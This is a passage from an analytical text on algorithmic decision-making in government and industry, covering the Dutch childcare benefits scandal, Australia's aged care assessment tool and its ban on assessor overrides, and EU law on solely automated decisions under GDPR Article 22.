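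Showing the reviewer the score of 0.85 would not help much, because he would know how suspicious to be but not what to be suspicious of. Even if he approves the application, he corrects only one outcome and leaves the scoring as it was. Somebody has to compare thousands of files to notice that the model keeps selecting single mothers without Dutch nationality. The ministry admitted that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but had not thought enough about its results as a whole. In late 2019, officials described the 1,000 highest childcare scores to an advisory committee. City dwellers, single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among them.

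Withholding the reasons was a design choice. In September 2021 the tax authority decided to test a simpler method on 500 rent benefit applications. The method used fixed indicators, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the applicant does not know which figure to enter. Staff knew which indicator had led to an application's selection and told the applicant.

### One family's path through the process

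This example is invented, but it follows the steps that investigators documented. A single mother has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. She receives €10,800 in benefit and owes the other €1,200, but she is short of money and pays only €1,000. When she takes on more hours at work and reports more childcare, the model gives the change a score near 1. The tax authority keeps paying her existing benefit but withholds the increase until an official has reviewed the file. A new applicant would have received nothing while waiting, sometimes for several months.

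The official writes to ask for her contract and proof of payment. She sends what she has, but one document is missing, or the authority loses it. A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. In 221 of them, the parent had not fully answered the request for information. The law required staff to send a reminder before stopping the benefit, but they sent one in only 71 of these cases. Some teams stopped the benefit in the same letter that reminded the parent to reply. If she asks what is missing, she may never find out. Amnesty International reports that the authority consistently refused to explain its decisions.

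The official then discovers the missing €200. Until October 2019, the authority could treat an incomplete contribution as grounds for withdrawing the whole benefit, so it demands all €10,800 back. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she paid, she would have owed €180.

Because the debt is above €3,000, the authority may also label her as having acted with intent or gross negligence, without checking whether she did. If it does, she loses the right to repay in instalments. The authority gave this label in 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare cases that the model selected. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes or went bankrupt after such repayment demands.

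She objects, loses and goes to court. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepts the all-or-nothing rule, so the judges do not weigh €10,800 against €200. In the government's sample, 46 of 67 objections and requests for revision succeeded. But fixing a problem such as a lost document was easier than challenging the rule, and this mother had underpaid.

### What the algorithm did and did not cause

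Most of the damage to this family comes after the model has produced its score. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020), a parliamentary committee's report for the lower house, examined those later stages and blamed all three branches of the state.

The committee's criticism of the legislature goes back to 2004, when the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause for unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the tax authority would have to work like a machine to handle so many payments and that exceptions would slow it down. Parliament passed the law without the clause. The authority then treated parents in groups, which risked penalising honest ones, and treated mistakes as fraud. The judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, although the committee believed the law did not require it. According to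 Amnesty International, the authority also had a financial motive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them.

The committee said little about the algorithm because parliament had left risk profiles that used nationality out of the committee's assignment. However, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the algorithm's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International called it racial profiling, but described the algorithm as a "small but important" part of the scandal.

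According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the model would select someone of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for other people in 2014, and 5.74 times in 2018. These ratios do not isolate the effect of the nationality indicator, because the groups may also have differed in income, family size and the amount of benefit they received.

Human investigators produced an even larger disparity. For cases taken up by CAF, a team that looked for organised fraud, the 2014 ratio was 16.10. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The comparison is imperfect because the authority sometimes added the model's scores to CAF's information, but it is still evidence against the idea that officials would have chosen more fairly without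 the software.

The government's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, tested whether selection by the model led to harsher treatment. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications from about 80,000 people, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of those applications. Staff who had never handled the model's cases compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 that the authority had picked for checking in other ways. They found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly, and officials had phoned those applicants somewhat more often. Officials had also marked those applicants more often for a manual check of every future change, in 233 of 600 childcare cases against 186 of the 600 picked in other ways.

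Two professors validated the study, but its design limits what it can establish. The comparison groups also consisted of people whom the authority considered high-risk, so equal treatment could mean that everyone under scrutiny suffered equally. The comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. The researchers recorded the steps that officials took but did not judge whether the decisions were right, or whether the model should have selected the person at all.

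The study also reports that about 5,500 of the people selected are officially recognised victims of the scandal. This figure does not measure how many people the model harmed, because some of the 5,500 might have faced the same demands without the model, and others it selected may have gone months without money and never been recognised as victims. Most of the selections concerned rent benefit, which was not at the centre of the scandal.

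The model therefore influenced who came under scrutiny, and it selected poor, single and non-Dutch applicants far more often than others. The recovery rules and the people who enforced them determined how much a family under scrutiny had to repay. If the authority had chosen applications by lottery, it would still have demanded €10,800 over a missing €200, but from a different mix of families.

### The cabinet's fall and the inquiries

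The committee published its findings on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021. That day the cabinet also issued its formal reply, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), and a decision on flat-rate compensation. According to a later cabinet response, the cabinet wrote in that reply of a "black page" in the history of Dutch government and a "deep sense of shame". Four days later, Omtzigt and Van Dam (2021), in *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Van Dam*, asked the government to prepare a state commission on the rule of law because they feared the same problems existed elsewhere in government.

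The data protection authority fined the Minister of Finance in December 2021 for using nationality in a discriminatory way. A fine on a ministry comes out of public funds, so it puts little direct pressure on the officials involved. The finding of discrimination probably mattered more, because it gave parents an official ruling on a question the 2020 committee had not examined.

Parliament then ordered a fuller inquiry into why the scandal had happened. Its report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to people and the law", came out in February 2024. This inquiry did cover the model, and faulted it for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias. The ministry had told parliament in 2021 that staff used only indicators with predictive value. Both claims could be partly true, since an indicator can predict which files reviewers will reject while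 being a poor predictor of who is entitled to benefit.

The House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* summarises the inquiry's broader conclusions in English. The inquiry repeated the charge against all three branches of government, including members of parliament, who had actively contributed to the tough policy on fraud. It warned that the underlying patterns remained and that more scandals could follow.

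### Compensation and trust

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least that amount, so the payments totalled at least €570 million. A flat payment spares parents from having to prove each loss, a requirement that would be especially unfair to people who had already suffered from demands for paperwork. But it included nothing specifically for discrimination, and parents with larger losses still needed an individual assessment. Poor cooperation between agencies and changing political demands slowed the work, and some parents faced years of waiting.

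In December 2024 the operation was still under way, and the government had not yet decided whether to compensate people for being selected by the model. That question is hard because an unlawful indicator may have contributed to a selection without being necessary for it. The ministry's 2022 analysis found that most of those selected would probably have remained in the highest risk group even if they had scored differently on any single characteristic.

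Money may not restore victims' trust in the state. Van Nispen (2024), the inquiry's chair, said when presenting its findings that the damage to some victims' trust in the branches of the state could not be repaired. This testimony concerns the people most affected and does not measure national opinion.

A clear drop in national trust between 2018 and 2022 would not prove that the scandal caused it, because the cabinet fell during the coronavirus pandemic, which also changed how people saw their government. A better test would follow affected parents and similar unaffected ones from before the authority's demands until after them. Attributing distrust to automation would be harder still, because for years parents could not find out that the model existed. Someone who receives an unexplained demand for €10,800 is likely to blame the tax authority, whether a model or a person selected the file.

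### Did the institutions work?

Dutch institutions arguably did their job. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule on 23 October 2019. Parliament questioned ministers and senior officials under oath, the cabinet took responsibility, and voters could judge the parties at an election two months later. In terms of institutional stability, this is a better record than Australia's after Robodebt.

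The timing weakens that case. A civil servant at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full recovery was a severe penalty for parents who did not know they had done anything wrong. The rule survived for another six years. In a speech accepting the 2024 inquiry's findings (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the speaker said that checks and balances had not functioned and that nobody had acted on the warnings. The resignation also had limited practical effect. The cabinet stayed on as caretaker, Rutte's party won the most seats at the next election, and Rutte became prime minister again.

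Parliament had particular trouble overseeing the model because members could not have judged its effects from what the finance ministry told them. The tax authority had told the data protection authority before July 2020 that CAF had used the risk scores. But in December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the model had played no part in CAF investigations within the benefits division. It corrected this only in April 2022, after questions from journalists.

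The tax authority itself, not any of these institutions, stopped using the model in November 2019, because it needed the reviewers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It made the decision permanent in July 2020, when managers concluded that the model did not comply with data protection law. According to the government's 2024 study, the authority will never use the model again, but some form of risk selection remains necessary because staff cannot check every application. The study also describes a second trial of a new model for rent benefit. In May 2026, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

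## Australian aged care: assessors forbidden to change the result

Aged care assessors in Australia cannot change the level of funding that software assigns to an older person, even though they may spend three hours with that person and often know the case better than anyone else involved. This ban took effect on 1 November 2025, when the Aged Care Act 2024 came into force and a new program, Support at Home, began funding help for older people to stay in their own homes. The Dutch officials had nearly the reverse problem, since they could change a family's payment but did not know why the model had picked the file.

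The federal health department developed the software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), as part of the response to a royal commission on aged care. In 2021, the commission recommended replacing two separate assessment processes with one.

### From interview to funding level

Assessors work for organisations that hold five-year assessment contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. They visit or telephone the older person, ask set questions about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enter the answers. Depending on the answers, they may add one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, for instance of memory or depression. They can also type notes into free-text fields.

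The algorithm then works through three layers, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described in papers released under freedom of information law. It identifies what the person can do, then accounts for how well their needs are already being met. Last, it adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that make someone harder to support than other people with similar abilities and help. The published Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight.

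The result for people who qualify for ongoing Support at Home services is one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that the department insists the classification algorithm is not artificial intelligence because it follows fixed rules.

An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then approves the services and the level. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), clinical delegates can approve every level, while non-clinical delegates can approve only entry-level help, equipment and home modifications. The assessor uses her notes to write a support plan for how the person will use the money, but the algorithm does not use those notes when it sets the amount.

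Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease needs help to shower and dress, and his wife helps him every day. The assessor records that he needs this help and gets it. She adds in the notes that his wife will have heart surgery in six weeks and won't be able to lift him for months afterwards. If no set question covers a carer's planned operation, the algorithm treats the need as met and returns level 3, though the assessor would have chosen level 5. She can't fix this by correcting an answer, because all the answers are accurate.

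Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the IAT repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of rapidly deteriorating cases, including those of people with motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. It also reports that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him.

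### How the override disappeared

The designers added the ban later. Work on the IAT began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors. A trial in 2023 collected about 22,000 assessments of real people. *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a 2026 Senate hearing, quotes the department's Julia Atkinson as saying that the override was available during the trial period.

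The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the live trial on the understanding that a human might still make the final funding decision. It advised that a classification system intended for funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's funding. It wrote that its review did not cover whether this system would perform well enough to remove the human. It also found that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The department later built the algorithm from those data, so this gap could have affected people with dementia in particular.

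Officials told the hearing that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. When senators asked who had made the decision, Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, said only that it was "made by government". Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. HelloCare reported that a guide for assessors from May 2025, a year after that budget, still allowed them to accept or adjust the result, and that the software had buttons for doing both.

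The department issued the new instructions on 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect. Assessors could still override the result to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term help such as end-of-life care. They were forbidden to use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The override button remained, with a prompt for a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors pressed the button and to raise improper use with their employers as part of managing the contracts.

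Senator Paul Scarr objected to how the ban on overrides was introduced (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*). He pointed out that rule 81-10, which the guidance cites as its authority, does not mention overrides. He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and nobody had suggested to the committee that guidance banning overrides would follow. The department reads the Act as requiring each funding level to follow the criteria in the rules, so a delegate has no power to choose a different one. That reading is plausible, and the Ombudsman later took the same view of the law. It strengthens Scarr's complaint about scrutiny, because it means the rules removed a professional's judgement without any wording that would have alerted the committee.

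### A decision-maker in name

At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. "They're basically handed information, and they can't change it," he said, "but they're the decision maker." Atkinson answered that the delegate checked whether the assessor had filled in the tool properly. In her account, the assessor does not decide the algorithm's outcome. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said, and to confirm that the entries describe the person accurately.

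This is partly right. A clerk who grants a pension at a fixed age checks the applicant's date of birth and decides nothing else. Nobody accuses the clerk of rubber-stamping, because age is the only legal criterion and the clerk has checked it. In aged care, checking the facts takes skill. A frail man may say that he manages his own meals when his fridge is empty.

The comparison fails because home support is supposed to match a person's needs, and assessing needs is the assessor's profession. She may certify the answers the software uses to calculate a level of support, but she may not say whether that level meets the person's needs. In the bus driver's case, the answers are accurate and the calculation follows the rules, so she and the delegate have both done their jobs as Atkinson described them. Neither has the authority to act on the fact that he will soon have nobody to help him shower.

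In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the assessor has good epistemic access to the person and causal power over the entries, but no causal power over the result. For ongoing home support, the override button is not a real option. The decision still goes out in the delegate's name, so when the family complains, she is close to being a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an outcome she had little control over.

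There is no responsibility gap here, however, because the government chose the algorithm and the ban and can reverse both. Its members have been reluctant to say so plainly. Liao reports that when a radio interviewer pressed Sam Rae, the aged care minister, on whether a human could override the classification, he did not answer directly and said, "An algorithm is just a process."

### What the review figures measure

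An older person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. At the time of the hearing, the department had registered around 800 review requests since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

Liao gives later figures of 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606. It upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The other 65 cases are unexplained. Defenders and critics of the tool could correctly quote very different rates of change, because the 132 changed decisions are 13 per cent of all requests, 22 per cent of those finalised, and 59 per cent of the 224 cases in which the department either upheld or changed the decision.

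None of these percentages is the tool's error rate. If the IAT gave too little funding to 100 of 1,000 people, its error rate would be 10 per cent. If ten of those 100 people asked for a review, along with ten people whose results were right, and the reviewers corrected five results, they would have changed 25 per cent of the decisions they reviewed. That figure would still be 25 per cent if the tool had underfunded 300 people but the same 20 reviews had taken place.

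Assessors completed more than 200,000 IAT assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, the 989 requests came from fewer than one in a hundred people assessed. Many of the others were presumably satisfied, and those who received too much had no reason to ask for a review. But the people with the most to gain from a review are often ill, and some have dementia or no family to write the letter.

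Reviews can also miss errors, or change a decision that was correct when it was made. A reviewer who must apply the same criteria would probably uphold the bus driver's level 3, because the criteria produced it. Another decision might change because the person's health had worsened since the interview. Delegates can separately request a correction within 42 days when they notice a mistake in an assessment, and these corrections need not appear among the reviews.

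Measuring the error rate would take a different kind of study, such as one in which experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results. Researchers could then compare the two sets of results and follow what happened to each person. A commentary in Aged Care Insite notes that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people need. It warns that the algorithm may give systematically less than experts would, and that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. The warning is reasonable, but without such studies nobody knows whether there is a shortfall or how large it is.

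The figures show that complaints rose nearly sixfold, and in seven months rather than twelve. The increase could reflect worse results, new rules, publicity or all of these.

### The case for consistency

The government defends the ban as a matter of fairness. Pugh told the senators that assessors had so much discretion under the old system that people with similar clinical needs often received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level four, the highest level under the old program, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Some people received more than they needed, and A$4 billion in unspent funds built up in the program.

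The department also stresses that aged care money is limited. If an assessor gives one client more than he needs, someone else has to wait longer or go without. An algorithm gives the same level to everyone with the same answers, whichever assessor enters them, so it can't favour an articulate applicant with a forceful daughter over a quiet one who lives alone and has the same answers. The alternative to automated decisions may be a system in which much depends on luck, though people who object to them often compare them with a careful and sympathetic official.

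The evidence for this case is suggestive. The rates by jurisdiction are not adjusted for need, and a region with sicker applicants should have a higher rate of approvals at level four. Still, a range from about a fifth to three-fifths is hard to attribute to health alone. The unspent money is weaker evidence of over-allocation, because people may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a provider.

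Consistent results also depend on consistent interviews. The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may record the same man differently, especially if one of them never sees him. Pugh said that about 24 per cent of IAT assessments were done by telephone. An assessor in the bus driver's living room can see him struggle to stand up, but one on the phone has to rely on what he tells her. Because the formula is fixed, differences in what they record carry through to his funding level.

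Assessments can be consistent but still too low. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate by the official who monitors the system, accepts that the IAT was meant to make assessments consistent, but argues that the tool and other features of the program also serve to ration access and limit spending. The Inspector-General believes that long waits, charges and flaws in the tool are too often hastening people's decline and pushing them into hospital or residential care. If so, some of the savings on home care lead to larger costs in hospitals and residential care.

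### Could assessors keep an override?

Pugh described a problem of unexplained variation. A rule could address it by making the algorithm's result the default and letting a clinical delegate override it with written reasons. The department would then have a common baseline for measuring every override, which it lacked under the old system. If one office overrode 4 per cent of results and another 30 per cent, auditors could read the reasons and find out whether the second office had sicker clients or looser standards.

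The software already prompts assessors for a reason when they override its result, and the department monitors how often each organisation does so. The department uses this information to discourage overrides of ongoing funding, but could also use it to find faults in the algorithm. For example, two hundred notes about carers awaiting surgery would show that the questionnaire needed another question. Under the ban, an assessor who disagrees with the result has no reason to record the disagreement. Officials at the hearing could not say how many times delegates had challenged the outcome.

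A ban on overrides may also lead assessors who think a result is unfair to change the answers they enter instead. It is not known whether assessors do this, but the temptation is obvious, and altered answers are harder to audit than open overrides.

Cost is the better argument for the ban. Assessors meet the client but not the people further down the queue, so most of their overrides would probably raise the client's result. The bill now before parliament would make this more likely because, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, it would let assessors overturn results that understated a person's needs or priority. With a fixed budget, each increase takes something from another person, who has no assessor arguing for them. The government could require a second signature once overrides pass a certain rate, or it could fund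 the increases. Both options would cost money, but they are compatible with standard assessments.

So standardisation requires limits on overrides, but not a ban on them. How well such a system worked would depend on whether assessors overrode the right results. Assessors could override results during the trials, but the government has published no evidence on whether they overrode the right ones.

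### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the stalled bill

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) criticised the investigation for covering complaints about the system but not the algorithm. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, made the same objection.

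On 26 October, the Ombudsman published findings that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*. Assessors were not allowed to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman said the IAT was a "technological black box" without more openness. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on transparency and independent auditing.

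A departmental official had argued the opposite in an email of 19 October 2025, which is among the released papers. It says that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it "is not a black box model". Both descriptions fit, because the formulas are simple enough for a statistician to check but outsiders had not seen them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether experts would be able to reproduce individual results from it.

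The investigators did not test whether the IAT's results were clinically correct, so the critics in April were partly right. The Ombudsman did not repeat its 2017 mistake of vouching for Robodebt's debts, but the most important factual question about the IAT, how often its results are wrong, remains unanswered.

The department replied that the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Neither set of assessments shows how the tool performs when its result is final.

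The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

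Under the announced change, clinical delegates would refer a case to the department when the automated result does not reflect the person's needs, according to CareVision, which sells software to care providers. The delegates' own powers would barely change. A small central team might judge these cases more consistently than hundreds of delegates, which suits the government's aim. But it would be working from a file about someone its members had never met, and a person with motor neurone disease may not have time to wait again.

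Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let qualified assessors vary the result. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people who believed the algorithm had misjudged them since 1 November 2025 could ask for a new assessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July with the support of the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Labor, the governing party, voted against it. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that Rae meanwhile promised the government's own form of human oversight.

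The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there. The override had not returned by late November, when a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legal changes to allow it. According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, the committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays and forced people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil adds that an override would not fix the scoring itself, which is a good reason for the independent review as well.

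A similar dispute has begun over the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with disabilities. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that putting an algorithm in control of this support and removing humans will damage people's lives. When the Senate debated changes to the scheme in August 2026, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the government's budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. Those savings come from the whole package, and the share due to automated assessment is unknown. A Senate inquiry had earlier asked, in an interim report, for clearer rules on automated decisions, and proposed amendments included more transparency about them. Disabled people have reason to ask, before the system starts, whether an assessor who disagrees with a result will be able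 to change it.

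## The right to a human decision and the role of consent in European and British law

The European Union, unlike Australia, has a general law that entitles people to have a human decide their case. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits the decisions that companies and public bodies may leave entirely to software. Britain kept the article when it left the EU but replaced it in February 2026 with rules that permit more automation and rely more on people to object afterwards.

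European and British law both set special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those made with no meaningful human involvement. A person's rights can therefore depend on what a staff member did with the software's result, and the person affected seldom gets to see that.

### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An explanatory passage in the regulation gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

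In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR, though worded as a right, is a prohibition in principle. An organisation can break it even if nobody complains, which matters to a rejected borrower or job applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision.

The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In each case the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as health records, ethnic origin and religious belief, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

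So even in the EU, a person may become involved only after the software has decided. A bank with a valid exception can refuse an application automatically and wait for the applicant to object before having someone review it.

The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. A ride-hailing company could not match thousands of drivers and passengers by hand, so automated matching is probably necessary. Closing a driver's account over low ratings is different, because an employee could review the file the next morning. Lending falls in between, because banks assessed loans by hand for centuries, but not within two minutes or at today's cost. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the same decision.

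### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the removal of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

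If SCHUFA was right, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA had no duty to explain an automated decision because, by its own account, it had not made one.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. A German court had found that banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, calculating it already significantly affected the applicant, and no human took part in the calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covered it. The German court seriously doubted that national law supplied one, because the relevant provision regulated how lenders use scores, not how agencies produce them.

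The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's usual limit. If the bank refuses 990 of them, the score has plainly determined the outcome. If its staff study payslips and approve 400, it probably has not. The cases in between are uncertain, and even a high rate of agreement between staff and the score is ambiguous, because a careful loan officer would often reach the same result as an accurate score. To tell whether an officer assessed the application or merely followed the score, a court would need to know what she looked at and whether she could have decided differently.

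The ruling also makes an agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score can count as a decision if the bank that receives it follows it blindly, but only as information if the bank does not, and SCHUFA may not know which is the case.

This reasoning could apply well beyond credit. Officials made the final decision on every file that the Dutch tax authority's model selected, but new applicants received no money while they waited for that decision. The score led to this wait without any human judgement, so the selection itself was arguably a solely automated decision.

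### When the human only confirms

Under EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Australia's aged care delegates would fail this test because they are not allowed to change a funding level.

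The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, goes further and defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This standard is demanding because an attentive reviewer with full authority could still make a system's results worse, and nobody would discover it without comparing many decisions.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it suspected of fraud. It argued that its systems only flagged possible fraud and that a specialist team then reviewed each case. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal judges were not convinced that the team's role in the decisions was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, they ordered the company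 to explain automated systems, including one that scored how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

The court put the burden on Uber, which had access to the evidence, by asking what its reviewers had contributed. A driver in London cannot find out whether an employee in another country spent twenty minutes or ten seconds on his file, but Uber can if it records what its reviewers open, how long they take and how often they disagree with the software.

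A later case against Uber was simpler because no human reviewers were involved. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over accounts that Uber had blocked between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. In its statement *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and says they were significant because a blocked driver can no longer earn money through the platform.

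Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber has appealed. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the company considers the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped. The fine does not settle whether the people Uber has since added do more than the symbolic act of the Amsterdam case.

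### What the person must be told

An organisation that makes a solely automated decision about a person must tell them so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Until 2025 it was unclear how much information this required. Companies that regarded their formulas as secret, such as SCHUFA, tended to disclose very little.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

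Suppose a lender turns down a man with a score of 61 when the minimum is 65. A complete list of the forty variables and their weights would be of little use to him. It would be much more useful to tell him that he would have scored 70 without a missed payment recorded in March, because he could then dispute the record if he had made that payment. The parents in the Dutch scandal and the recipients of Robodebt letters never received an explanation of this kind.

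An explanation that names one changed variable can still mislead. The man might also have passed with a longer employment history or a different address, and a company that chooses which to mention can leave out the one that embarrasses it. If his postcode lowered his score by ten points, he would want to know, even though he could not easily change it.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. An agency that objects to disclosure must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much of it the customer can see.

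This right to an explanation applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22. If a loan officer has meaningfully considered the case, the applicant loses the special right to learn how the score worked, even if the officer gave it a lot of weight, and may therefore get less information than if the decision had been fully automated.

### Testing consent on a driver and a borrower

Explicit consent seems the most respectful of the three exceptions, because the person chooses. Under the GDPR, it must be informed, specific, freely given and revocable. Consent to an automated decision must also be an express statement, so merely continuing to use an app does not count.

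A ride-hailing platform might ask a driver who earns his entire income through it to agree that automated systems may make decisions about his account, including whether to close it. He gets no more trips until he agrees. Similarly, a borrower who needs €6,000 to repair her roof before winter might apply to her bank, which asks her to consent to an automated decision based on a credit agency's score.

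To give informed consent, the driver would have to know what kinds of behaviour can get him blocked, that no person will check first, and what happens to his earnings while he is blocked. The platform has a fair reason to keep some of this vague, since a precise account of its fraud detection would help people who cheat. But it could tell him that the software looks for unusual routes and cancelled trips, and keep the thresholds secret. It could also publish how many blocked drivers it later reinstates, since he can't judge the risk he is taking without some such figure.

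The bank asks the borrower for her consent, but the credit agency holds the information she needs to give informed consent. The same separation of roles left OQ with nobody to ask. The borrower has a right to obtain an explanation from the agency, but most people think of using it only after a refusal, when they have already consented.

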